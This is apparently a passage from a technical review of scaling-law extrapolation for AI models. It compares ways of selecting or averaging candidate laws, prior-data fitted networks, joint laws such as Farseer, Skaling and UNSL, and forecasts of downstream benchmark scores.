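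A recovery test can also require a selection rule to distinguish laws that fit the data almost equally well. *Assessing the functions underlying learning using by-trial and by-participant models* notes that, for some values of its constants, a four-constant curve is almost identical to a simpler three-constant one. BIC then picks the simpler curve even though the other generated the data. This mistake matters to a forecaster only if the two curves diverge beyond the ladder, as they would after a distant break. A useful test should therefore score the forecast as well as whether the rule chose the right law.

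Nobody appears to have published a general test of selection rules for neural scaling laws, with floors, breaks, sums of power laws and two-variable laws each serving as both the true law and the fitted family. The existing synthetic tests mostly fit a single family, and the wider comparisons use real runs whose true law is unknown. Before trusting a selection rule, a developer can still run a small version of this test with little computing, by simulating losses from each fitted law at the ladder's scales and noise level, refitting all the candidates, and comparing the forecasts with the known answers. If the rule often picks the wrong law in these simulations, its choice on the real ladder deserves little weight. Even if it does well, the true law could be missing from the developer's list of candidates.

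## Is averaging over several laws better than choosing one?

A forecaster who selects one law discards all the others, including some that fit the ladder almost as well. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, in *Bayesian model averaging* (1999), warn that analysts who then proceed as if the selected candidate had generated the data become overconfident and take bigger risks than they realize. The alternative is to keep several laws and average their forecasts:

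f = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + … + w_K·f_K

Here fₖ is the forecast of law k, and the weights wₖ are at least zero and add up to 1.

### Four ways to set the weights

| Method | Weights |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | wₖ = 1/K |
| Akaike weights | wₖ = exp(−Δₖ/2) / Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ/2), where Δₖ is law k's AIC minus the lowest AIC |
| Bayesian model averaging (BMA) | wₖ = πₖ·mₖ / Σⱼ πⱼ·mⱼ, where πₖ is the prior probability of law k and mₖ its marginal likelihood |
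| Stacking | The weights that maximize Σᵢ log(Σₖ wₖ·qₖᵢ), where qₖᵢ is the probability density that law k, fitted without run i, gives to run i's loss |

With equal weights, a law's share of the average depends on how many other laws the forecaster includes, regardless of how well each one fits. If the list contains a pure power law and a power law with a floor, each gets half the weight. Adding four more variants with floors raises the total weight on laws with floors to five sixths.

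Akaike weights convert differences in AIC into each law's share of the average. A law whose AIC is 2 higher than the best law's gets 37% as much weight as the best law, and one whose AIC is 10 higher gets 0.7% as much.

In BMA, the marginal likelihood is the probability of the measured losses under a law, averaged over the prior, which is the distribution of constants the forecaster considered plausible beforehand. A flexible law allows many constants that fit badly, and these lower its average. The weights therefore depend on the prior. If the forecaster lets the floor range from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 2, the marginal likelihood falls about tenfold, although the best fit stays the same. When the laws have equal prior probabilities and there are many runs, replacing AIC with BIC in the Akaike formula gives approximately the BMA weights.

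The methods differ in what they assume about the true law. According to *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), BMA is optimal when the candidates include the process that generated the data and the prior is correct. Statisticians call this situation M-closed. The situation is M-complete if the true law exists but isn't on the list, and M-open if the analyst knows that it isn't on the list and can't write it down. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) stresses that having the right formula isn't enough if the prior misrepresents how its constants vary.

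Stacking doesn't require the true law to be among the candidates. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) traces the method to Wolpert in 1992 and credits Clyde and Iversen (2013) with the argument that, when the true model is not among the candidates (outside the "M-closed" setting), the error on left-out data can approximate the expected error of a forecast. For a scaling law, this holds only if the left-out runs resemble the run being forecast. Akaike weights have a similar limitation, since AIC also compares laws only within the ladder.

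### Why Bayesian weights settle on one law

Each new run multiplies a law's likelihood by the probability that the law assigned to that run's result, so a small advantage compounds. Suppose two laws have the same number of constants, and the misfit of one grows by 0.1 more per run than the misfit of the other. After 20 runs the misfits differ by 2, and the better-fitting law has about 73% of the weight. After 100 runs they differ by 10, and its weight is 99.3%.

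This calculation can favour a better-fitting law even if that law is false. *Bayesian Aggregation* explains that when the true law isn't among the candidates, BMA almost always settles on the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. That divergence is the average gap between the log probabilities that the true law and the candidate give to new data. In a scaling ladder, the new data come from the same range of scales, so more runs can drive the weight of the law that extrapolates best towards zero.

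Akaike weights concentrate in the same way when one law fits clearly worse than another. But when a simpler law is true and a rival contains it plus one extra constant, the weights can't concentrate on the simpler law. The rival fits at least as well, so its AIC can be at most 2 higher, and the simpler law's weight never exceeds 0.73, however many runs there are.

### Averaging forecasts of 1.42 and 1.88

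The pure power law A and law B, which has a floor of 1.5, fit the four-run ladder discussed earlier about equally well. At C = 10⁹, a million times the largest run, they forecast losses of 1.42 and 1.88. Suppose the forecaster took the floor from earlier work, so that both laws have two fitted constants, and law A's AIC is lower by 2. (If the forecaster had fitted the floor, a difference of 2 in A's favour would mean a fitted floor of zero, and the two forecasts would be the same.) The Akaike weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the average is

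0.73 × 1.42 + 0.27 × 1.88 ≈ 1.54

Whether averaging is better than choosing one law depends on how the forecaster measures error. The table assumes that law A is true in 73% of such cases and law B in the other 27%, and that the true law's forecast is exact.

| Forecast | Root mean square error | Mean absolute error | Forecasts within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law A, 1.42 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 73% |
| Law B, 1.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 27% |
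| Average, 1.54 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0% |

The average has the lowest root mean square error because it avoids the largest miss. Its mean absolute error is worse than law A's. Its recovery rate is worse than that of either law alone, since 1.54 is 9% above one possible true value and 18% below the other.

Averaging can still have the advantage in squared error when the weights are somewhat wrong. With these weights, the average beats either forecast alone as long as the share of such cases in which law A is true is between 37% and 87%. Outside that range, the forecaster does better by always using the law that is usually right.

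More generally, the squared error of a weighted average equals the weighted average of the candidates' squared errors, minus the weighted variance of their forecasts. Averaging therefore does at least as well, in expected squared error, as picking one law at random according to the weights. It helps most when the forecasts differ widely and err in opposite directions. If the true loss were 1.65, law A would be 0.23 too low and law B 0.23 too high, while the average would be 0.11 too low.

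Averaging can't help when all the candidate laws err in the same direction by about the same amount. An average lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so if a break beyond the ladder left the true loss at 2.0, no weighted average of laws A and B could predict it. The same problem arose in the synthetic ladder of Mlodozeniec and Frei, where the true loss lay below every near-optimal forecast. Laws fitted to the same ladder are especially likely to share such an error, because the ladder contains no data from the next regime.

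### Mixing whole distributions

If each law forecasts a probability distribution instead of a single number, the forecaster can mix the distributions. Fragoso and Louzada (2015) give the formula for BMA, which in the notation here is

p(L) = Σₖ wₖ·pₖ(L)

where pₖ(L) is the probability density that law k gives to a loss of L. Suppose each forecast above has a standard deviation of 0.03. The mixture then has one peak near 1.42 and another near 1.88, with almost no probability at their average of 1.54. Its 90% interval runs from about 1.38 to 1.91. A forecaster who averaged the two numbers first and then attached the same standard deviation would report about 1.49 to 1.59, an interval that contains neither law's forecast.

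A mixture also does better than a single choice under a logarithmic score, which is the log of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual result. If law B is true, the mixture scores about 1.3 below law B's forecast, while law A's forecast scores more than 100 below it. Fragoso and Louzada cite Madigan and Raftery's earlier result that BMA has a better expected logarithmic score than a single candidate. BMA also gave better predictions on held-out data in the examples in *Bayesian Model Averaging*. But a mixture gives little protection when the actual result is far from what every component predicts, because the mixture's density is low there too.

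### Combining learning-curve formulas

Researchers first combined such formulas to predict how much an unfinished training run would improve. Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2014), in *Extrapolating Learning Curves of Deep Neural Networks*, recorded the accuracy of 800 image-classification networks during training. They tried Bayesian model averaging over several standard formulas, but it often gave too much weight to a single imperfect one. They took this as a sign that none of the formulas was exactly right.

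They therefore built one formula, a weighted sum of ten curves, and estimated the weights together with the curves' constants. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many plausible settings of the constants instead of finding one best fit. Because the curves are fitted together, their sum can follow a shape that none of them has alone.

The intervals were still far too narrow. Only about 30% of the final accuracies fell inside the 90% intervals, while 59% fell below them and 11% above. (The paper prints these shares as 0.30%, 0.59% and 0.11%, but they add up to 1.) The combined curves tended to keep rising after the real ones had flattened. Domhan and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to stop bad runs early, and overestimating a run's final accuracy only lets it continue longer.

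In *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015) combined 11 formulas to forecast the results of training runs. They stopped a run when its forecast probability of beating the best run so far was 5% or less. This cut the average search time for good settings on one image task from 40 hours to 18. They didn't compare the accuracy of the combined forecast with that of each formula alone, so the speed-up shows that the forecasts were useful but not that combining formulas improved them.

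The method also needs far more data than a scaling ladder provides. It has to estimate 48 unknowns, which include the parameters of the 11 formulas, their weights and the noise level. For some networks, Domhan and colleagues measured accuracy ten times per epoch and made their first forecast after 30 epochs, so that forecast had 300 measurements behind it. With a ladder of five runs, the prior would determine the weights almost entirely.

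*LCDB 1.0* (Mohr, Viering and colleagues, 2023) later compared the individual formulas more systematically. It assembled curves of error against training-set size for 20 standard classification algorithms on up to 246 datasets, fitted 15 formulas to the early part of each curve, and used them to forecast the curve's last point. It also included a baseline that repeated the last error observed in the early part.

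No formula did best throughout. Several with two or three constants were competitive when the fit covered only a small part of the data, and formulas with four constants did best once it covered more than about 20%. When the fit covered 80%, the baseline forecast the last point best, with an average rank of 5.2 out of 16. Its average rank for matching the fitted points, across all experiments, was 15.6. Mohr and colleagues didn't test averages, but weights based on the quality of the fit would have given the baseline almost no weight, even though it forecast best. However, that forecast extended the curve by only a quarter, and the baseline did much worse when the fit covered 5%.

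Some real curves have shapes that no average of the usual formulas can produce. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured error at four times as many training-set sizes as the original LCDB. It found that about 14% of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that error rose with more data or that improvement sped up where it should have slowed down. The share ranged from 1.5% for decision trees to 58% for one type of support vector machine. When a common four-constant power law was fitted to the curves, its typical squared error was over ten times smaller on steadily falling curves than on the others. A weighted average of curves that always fall also always falls, so averaging such formulas wouldn't have reproduced a rise.

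These results concern classical algorithms on tables of data, mostly with default settings, so the 14% doesn't carry over to language models.

### Networks that learn to average

Another approach trains a neural network to do the averaging. A prior-data fitted network (PFN) is a transformer trained on artificial curves to predict a probability distribution for the rest of a curve from part of it. To score well on average, its predictions must account for all the curves in the training distribution that could have produced the given points. Its forecast therefore approximates a Bayesian mixture over those curves, with the training distribution as the prior. The network produces this forecast in one pass, without fitting any formula.

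Adriaensen, Rakotoarison and colleagues applied averaging over several laws to learning curves in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023). They trained their network, LC-PFN, on weighted sums of formulas from the earlier work, and used only three because adding more gave no significant improvement. They then tested it on 10,000 new curves drawn from the same prior. Given the first 10% of each curve, LC-PFN had an average log-likelihood of 1.76, compared with 1.64 for the best MCMC setting. It took 0.05 seconds per curve, compared with 103 seconds for that MCMC setting.

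The researchers knew how these curves were generated, so this is close to a test on known laws. But LC-PFN and MCMC were both approximating the same average, so the result shows only which approximates it better. It doesn't test whether averaging is better than choosing one formula.

They also tested 20,000 real training curves from four benchmarks. The original MCMC method, with 11 formulas and a much looser prior, did clearly worse than LC-PFN on three of the benchmarks. On the fourth, the original MCMC method was the best when only the early part of each curve was available, probably because its looser prior suited those curves better.

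### NSL-PFN: a prior made of scaling laws

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* adapts the method to scaling laws. Its network, NSL-PFN, trained on 1.6 million artificial curves. The team generated each one as follows:

1. Choose one of three overall shapes: a single falling segment; two to four falling segments joined at random breaks; or a fall, a rise and another fall, as in double descent.
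2. For each falling segment, choose at random between M4 and a shifted power law, a·(1/x + d)^b, which also levels off at large scale. For a rising segment, use an S-shaped curve.
3. Draw the constants at random, rescale each segment to a random height, join the segments end to end and add noise.
4. Cut the curve at a random point, show the network the part before the cut, and train it to predict the part after.

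This training took about 2.6 hours on one A100 chip. The trained network can forecast a curve without being given its formula or number of breaks. In effect, its forecast averages over formulas and over possible breaks among the observed points.

In step 4, the cut always lies in the last segment for curves made only of falling segments, and in the rise or the final fall for double-descent curves. The network therefore learns that a rising curve will turn down, but its training includes no falling curve that breaks after the cut. The team chose this rule because a future break is too hard to predict from a falling curve, and allowing for one made the forecasts too uncertain and less accurate. As a result, NSL-PFN averages over breaks that have already happened, but its prior rules out a new break beyond a falling ladder. In one of the paper's double-descent examples, the network was given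 only the first fall and failed to predict the rise that followed.

The team tested NSL-PFN on the later parts of real curves from four sources and compared it with five formulas, including M4 and the BNSL, fitted both by a single best fit and by MCMC. The table shows the best result among the five formulas for each measure. Errors are root mean square differences in the logarithm, which are close to percentage errors when small. The last two columns give the average log-likelihood, where higher is better.

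| Curves | Error, best single fit | Error, best MCMC | Error, NSL-PFN | Log-likelihood, best MCMC | Log-likelihood, NSL-PFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (72) | 4.1% | 4.2% | 2.8% | 3.02 | 3.33 |
| Language tasks (44) | 2.2% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 2.53 | 2.77 |
| Language-model training runs (192) | 4.1% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.73 | 2.79 |
| Double descent (16) | 4.7% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 1.25 | 2.57 |

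NSL-PFN has the lowest error in every row, beating even the best of the five formulas, which a forecaster couldn't have identified in advance. The gain in likelihood is largest for double descent, where NSL-PFN typically gave the true value 3.7 times the density that the best MCMC fit did. On the language-model runs, LC-PFN had a likelihood of 2.80, slightly higher than NSL-PFN's.

The advantage on language tasks is less certain. The printed scores for the four language parts average about 2.2%, not 1.9%, and one of them repeats a figure from an image task. If those scores are right, NSL-PFN is barely ahead of the best single fit. On machine translation, the error was 2.5% for NSL-PFN and 1.4% for M4 with MCMC. The team suggests that these curves are so simple that allowing for double descent only makes the network's predictions worse.

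NSL-PFN's probabilities matched the actual frequencies better than those of the MCMC fits and LC-PFN on three of the four groups, but M4 with MCMC did better on images. The published scores still imply large gaps between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, typically 23 to 34 percentage points, though some of this may come from curves with very few points to check.

Most of these curves track performance as a model is trained on more data. Few resemble results from a series of separately trained models of increasing scale, and the test doesn't show how well NSL-PFN would forecast a run hundreds of times larger than any it was given.

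### How much the prior matters

The team also retrained the network with simpler priors. The table gives the error for each version.

| Curves in the prior | Image | Language tasks | Language-model runs | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted power law only | 6.4% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 13.1% |
| M4 only | 5.0% | 2.7% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Both formulas | 3.8% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 7.1% |
| Both, with breaks | 3.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
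| Both, with breaks and rising segments | 2.8% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 3.3% |

The first three rows come closest to a direct test of averaging over formulas, because they differ only in the prior. Using both formulas gave a lower error than using either alone on three groups. On double descent, the combination did worse than M4, and neither formula can describe a rise.

The last two rows show that including possibilities that don't occur can make predictions worse. Adding rising segments cut the error on double descent by about a third but raised it on language tasks by about a quarter. With the simplest prior, NSL-PFN would have done worse than the best single fit on three of the four groups. Its success therefore depends at least as much on the choice of artificial curves as on averaging.

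The team adjusted the prior by hand until its curves looked like real ones from various fields. If these included the benchmark curves, the scores partly measure fit rather than forecasting. An automatic search over the prior's settings improved the results only slightly, so the hand-chosen settings weren't extreme. But the prior leaves out new breaks, so no real curve from beyond such a break could have informed it.

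A learned average isn't always better than an ordinary fit, either. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which forecasts accuracy on language tasks, found that LC-PFN did about as well as a logistic law and worse than the networks trained for the paper. However, the logistic law and the BNSL got worse as the tests moved further from the training settings they had been fitted on.

### Averaging against selection on a known law

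Nobody appears to have compared choosing one law with averaging by equal weights, Akaike weights, BMA or stacking, on data from several known scaling laws and at large extrapolation factors. The NSL-PFN comparison includes neither a weighted average of the five fitted formulas nor a rule for selecting among them. Nobody has published a test of how each weighting performs when the true law has a break beyond the ladder.

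A small test compares averaging with selection on the earlier five-run example, whose true law has a floor of 1.69. The aim is again to forecast the loss at 10²⁴ operations. One candidate law uses a floor assumed in advance, and the other fits the floor to the five runs. The table gives typical (root mean square) forecast errors, calculated to first order.

| Assumed floor | Use the assumed floor | Fit the floor | Select by AIC | Akaike weights | Equal weights |
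|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.69 (correct) | 0.007 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| 1.60 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.056 | 0.046 | 0.036 |
| 1.51 | 0.101 | 0.051 | 0.065 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| 1.42 | 0.152 | 0.051 | 0.057 | 0.062 | 0.080 |

Akaike weights beat selection by AIC in the first three rows. A tiny change in the noise can switch selection from one forecast to the other, whereas the weights change smoothly. Selection does better in the last row because the assumed floor is so far off that AIC usually rejects it, while the Akaike weights still give the bad forecast some influence.

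Equal weights do better still in the first three rows, although they ignore the fit. On a ladder this short, noise strongly affects the AIC difference. The Akaike weights favour the fitted floor most when noise has pushed it far from the assumed one, and its forecast is then often far off too. Equal weights avoid this problem, but they cannot reject a bad candidate, and in the last row they have the largest error of the three combined methods.

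When the assumed floor is 1.51 or 1.42, fitting the floor every time beats both averaging and selection. The forecaster can't tell from five runs which row applies, because the standard error of the fitted floor is 0.09. Averaging is therefore most useful when the forecaster has good reason to think every candidate is roughly right. Even the worst row is favourable in one respect, because the true law is still a power law with a floor, which one of the two candidates can match.

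## How accurate are extrapolations to real runs left out of the fit?

Tests on held-out runs seldom extrapolate far beyond the runs used in the fit. *Signal and Noise* (2025) fits scaling laws to models of 190 million to 1 billion parameters and predicts the performance of a model with 13 billion, but most tests extrapolate by much less than this factor of 13.

Any law looks good at a small extrapolation factor, because loss changes slowly with compute. Under the worked compute law from the first section, a prediction that loss stays at its value for 10²¹ operations would be 2.7% too high at twice the compute and 8.4% too high at ten times. An error of 1% is therefore fairly good at a factor of 10 but ordinary at a factor of 2.

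Researchers also tend to reuse the held-out runs. They may design a formula after studying the runs they later test it on, or try several formulas and keep the one that best predicts them. The reported error is then likely to be lower than the error on a new run.

### Letting parameters and data interact

In Chinchilla's law, extra data lowers the loss of a small model and a large one by the same amount. Two recent laws drop this assumption. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 language models, using roughly 3 million hours on H100 chips. They found that loss falls with data as a power law whose size and exponent both depend on the number of parameters. Their law, Farseer, has nine constants:

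L(N, D) = exp(a₃·N^γ + b₃) + exp(a₂·N^β + b₂)·D^(−exp(a₁·N^α + b₁))

The first term is the loss that a model of size N would reach with unlimited data, and the second is the part that more data can remove. They first subtracted the losses of two runs with the same N but different D, which cancelled the first term and gave a data exponent for each model size. They then fitted a curve through those exponents, and finally fitted the first term to the remaining loss.

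On six held-out runs, Farseer's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for Chinchilla's law. The largest of these models had 25.1 billion parameters, and Farseer's error on it was 0.47%. Li and colleagues describe this model as more than an order of magnitude beyond the fit. They probably mean in compute, because their released grid goes up to 6.4 billion parameters, which makes this model only about 4 times larger.

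Farseer's error in predicting the 6.4-billion-parameter models was 0.6% when the largest model in the fit had 1.9 billion parameters, a 3.4-fold extrapolation. The error was 0.06% when the largest had 5.4 billion, a 1.2-fold extrapolation. The same law can therefore look ten times more accurate on the same target just because the fit includes more runs and extends closer to the target.

The second law comes from a team at Meta. *Skaling* keeps Chinchilla's two terms and adds one constant, k:

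L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This is the six-constant formula mentioned earlier. It reduces to Chinchilla's law when k = 1. On the two main grids, the fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45. With k below 1, extra data helps a large model more than a small one.

The team tested three laws on 404 runs from the Farseer grid and 134 runs of its own. The table gives average errors. The factors for the "larger models" rows assume evenly spaced model sizes.

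| Held-out runs | Extrapolation factor | Chinchilla | Farseer | Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer grid, larger models | about 1.7 in parameters | 1.48% | 2.37% | 0.47% |
| Farseer grid, seven distant runs | up to about 7 in parameters | 2.46% | 2.43% | 2.31% |
| Meta grid, larger models | about 2 in parameters | 0.83% | 0.90% | 0.39% |
| Meta grid, three distant runs | over 10 in compute | 5.17% | 3.98% | 0.70% |

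Skaling's advantage is large in three rows and almost disappears in the second, which is one of the two hardest tests.

The second row also conflicts with Farseer's own result. Chinchilla's error on the distant runs is similar in both papers, at 2.68% and 2.46%, so the targets were probably similar too. But Farseer's error rose from 0.50% to 2.43% when the Meta team fitted it. The team left the largest models on the grid out of its fit, which may explain part of the difference. Farseer's nine constants are also hard to fit. The standard deviation of its error across resampled fits was 1.93 points, compared with 0.18 for Skaling. The team tried several optimizers, including Farseer's own procedure, but none gave a substantially better fit.

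### Forecasting the most expensive runs

Another test in *Skaling* is closer to what developers do. The team sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter, held out the eight highest-compute runs in each group, and fitted each law to the rest. Model sizes on this grid rise by about 19% a step, so eight steps at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters multiply compute by roughly 16.

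| Law | Average error, all 112 held-out runs | Error near the best ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Skaling | 0.60% | 0.88% |
| Farseer | 0.80% | 1.20% |
| Separate power law with a floor for each ratio | 0.99% | 0.77% |
| Chinchilla | 2.34% | 3.47% |

Skaling's overall error is 3.9 times lower than Chinchilla's. But near the best ratio of tokens to parameters, where many developers train, the simplest method did slightly better than any of the joint laws. A joint law is useful for developers who still have to choose a ratio, but those who have already settled on one and have a ladder at that ratio may gain nothing from it.

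These errors are also weak evidence about much larger runs. The table below gives forecasts for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, using the rounded constants that the Meta team published for its own grid.

| Parameters | Compute | Chinchilla forecast | Skaling forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.17 | 2.07 |
| 100 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.95 | 1.72 |
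| 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.85 | 1.51 |

The Chinchilla and Skaling laws agree inside the grid. At about 10²² operations they differ by nearly 5%, and Skaling clearly predicts the held-out runs there better. By 10²⁶ the gap has grown to 0.34, and no run on the grid provides evidence about it. Most of the gap comes from the floor, which is 1.75 in the Chinchilla fit and 1.14 in the Skaling fit. The Meta team's fits give low floors, including one close to zero on the Farseer data. The team warns against over-interpreting them, because a smaller k can compensate for a lower floor, much as the exponent does in simpler laws.

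### A law for everything, and a test by another team

Caballero and colleagues built their Unified Neural Scaling Law (UNSL) to take any number of inputs, such as parameters, tokens, the amount of distinct data and the learning rate. Its building block is a BNSL in several variables, which starts from a product of powers b·x₁^(−c₁)·x₂^(−c₂)·… instead of a single power. The full law combines sums of these blocks:

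y = a₀ + 1/(1/G + 1/a₂), where G = Q + 1/(Q′ + 1/a₁)

The sum Q describes ordinary learning, and the term with Q′ describes overfitting, which matters only when the model sees the same data repeatedly. The constant a₀ is the floor, and a₂ limits how far the result can rise above it. Q and Q′ can also include terms for settings that do harm when too large, such as the learning rate.

The UNSL had the lowest extrapolation error on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. The comparison also included Chinchilla's law, an extension of that law for repeated data, and three simplified versions of the UNSL, but not M4, which takes a single input. One of the simplified versions, a BNSL in several variables with its floor removed, had the lowest error on two image tasks and no language tasks. The table shows some typical errors, as root mean square differences in the logarithm.

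| Held-out results | Chinchilla's law or its extension | BNSL without a floor | UNSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language loss, Hoffmann and colleagues' runs | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Language loss, transformers with a constant learning rate | 7.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Language, with repeated data | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet error rate, three inputs | 25% | 4.6% | 1.7% |

Flexibility alone can't explain the UNSL's lead over its cut-down versions, because Caballero and colleagues prove that all of them can approximate any smooth surface given enough breaks. The versions differ in where they put floors, ceilings and sums. The team chose the UNSL's structure partly from patterns it had observed in scaling data, so a test on somebody else's data would be stronger evidence. The comparison also omits laws such as Farseer and Skaling, which would have been harder to beat on language than Chinchilla's.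 The paper's clearest stated extrapolation factor is about ten in several inputs at once, on an artificial task in which a small network has to work out whether four hidden bits out of 40 contain an odd number of ones.

A different team, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), tested extrapolation in *RoboJEPA*. Their models learn to predict how a robot's camera views, encoded as lists of numbers, will change after a series of actions. The team fitted four scaling laws to models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then used them to forecast the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. The extrapolation spans a factor of 4 in parameters and apparently less than 10 in compute.

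| Law | Forecast error, real robot | Forecast error, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Second-order power law | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| BNSL, one break | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
| UNSL, one break | 0.0014 | 0.0057 |

The second-order law is L = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C), so its excess loss, L − E, follows a parabola on log-log axes instead of a straight line. The forecast quantity is about 0.22 for the largest models on the real robot, so the smallest error is about 0.3% of that value and the plain power law's error is about 0.9%.

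One extra constant cut the error by a factor of about three. The BNSL has two more constants than the second-order law but did worse, and the UNSL did worse than the plain power law in simulation. Similarly, the one well-placed constant in Skaling helped more than the four in Farseer. Skaling's constant, k, didn't always help, though. When the Meta team fitted Skaling to Hoffmann and colleagues' original runs and to a set of models tested on code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the forecasts were about as good as Chinchilla's.

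Zholus and colleagues chose the second-order law because it forecast the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models best, so only a still larger model could test that choice cleanly. There is reason to be careful with the law because it is a parabola, which has to keep bending. With the constants fitted to the real-robot data, the local exponent goes from −0.14 at the smallest run to −0.53 at the largest, and would reach −0.85 at 10²⁶ operations. There the law puts the error at its floor of 0.218, whereas the plain power law forecasts 0.195. Below about 10¹⁸ operations, the second-order law implies that more compute makes the model worse.

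### From loss to benchmark scores

Developers mostly care about what a model can do, which can't be read directly from a loss forecast. The common approach is to fit a scaling law that predicts loss from compute, then a curve that predicts task scores from loss, but the second step often fails.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study in which scores were supposed to follow a simple function of loss. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to interpret, or jumped suddenly. The 39% is the share of tasks whose points follow a smooth curve, not the share whose left-out runs were predicted correctly, because a task can look smooth across the fitted runs and still depart from the curve at larger scales.

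The trends also depended on choices that seem harmless. To compare models trained on different texts, researchers have to measure every model's loss on the same text. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a question-answering task, than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study's models but followed a clean scaling law in another's, although the studies shared some training collections. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

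RoboJEPA gives a clear example of a sudden jump. The models' prediction error fell smoothly with compute, but no model succeeded at having the robot push an object to a target until about 10²² operations. Every run in a ladder ending at 10²¹ would have scored zero on this task, and no formula fitted to those scores alone could predict when success begins.

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced through the steps of the scoring:

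1. Take the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer, among everything it could have written.
2. Convert this to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed choices, to get the correct answer's share.
4. Mark the question right if the correct answer has the largest share.

They did this for five model families on twelve benchmarks, and for each question measured how strongly each step's result correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 after step 1. Step 2 doesn't change the order of the models, so the rank correlations stayed the same. After step 3, only 40% of questions were above 0.75, and step 4 weakened the correlations again.

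Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 3%. The model now gets the question right if the only other choice rises from 2% to 2.5%, but still gets it wrong if that choice rises from 2% to 4%. A forecaster needs to know how the probability of each wrong choice changes with scale, which ordinary scaling laws don't describe. Averaging over many questions cancels some of this noise, so the score on a whole benchmark can be easier to forecast than the answer to any one question.

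### Learning the curve from other models

Another option is to replace the formula with a network trained on the score curves of earlier models. NeuNeu, the network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, forecasts a model's later scores from its scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to individual words in a sample of text. It learned from 144 training runs of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. In the tests, it forecast the rest of a new run from the first 20%, which is an extrapolation by a factor of up to 5 in training data at a fixed model size. Some of the test models were much larger than the training models, with up to 12 billion parameters.

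Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a logistic curve from loss to score. On ten common benchmarks, the published errors average out as follows:

| Method | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Always predict the task's average score in the training runs | 5.5 |
| Logistic curve | 3.6 |
| BNSL | 3.5 |
| NeuNeu | 1.8 |

The BNSL's extra constants again made little difference, and it did worse than the logistic curve on six of the ten benchmarks.

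The two formulas received the true loss at every later point in the run, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, but unlike the network, they didn't see the run's own early scores. A version of the network that used only those early scores achieved about 90% of the full network's improvement over the logistic curve. Much of the gain may therefore come from starting the forecast at the model's current score. The baselines don't include a forecast that repeats the last observed score, so the comparison can't show how much.

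NeuNeu's intervals were reasonably well calibrated, with those meant to contain 80% of the scores containing 77.6%. NeuNeu also picked the better of two training runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curve.

### Do the laws beat simple rules?

Many developers choose training data without extrapolating a scaling law. They train small models on each candidate collection of text, rank the results, and assume the ranking will hold at a larger size. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared this method with scaling-law extrapolation, using models trained on 25 collections at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They used each method to predict which collection in every pair would produce the better billion-parameter model.

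Ranking by models of 150 million parameters was correct for about 80% of pairs. Each small model takes about 2% of the compute of the billion-parameter one, an extrapolation factor of about 50. None of the eight kinds of scaling law tested led to better decisions for the same compute.

When fitted to all the smaller models, five of the eight laws predicted the final accuracy itself fairly well, with average errors of 2.6 to 3.2 points. But the extrapolation factor was only 2.3, and by the usual 6ND estimate, training the smaller models takes almost 80% as much compute as training the target model. The other three laws had average errors of 17 to 65 points. Two of them predicted accuracy directly from scale, and the third was the five-constant law, whose constants can't be determined from a single ratio of tokens to parameters.

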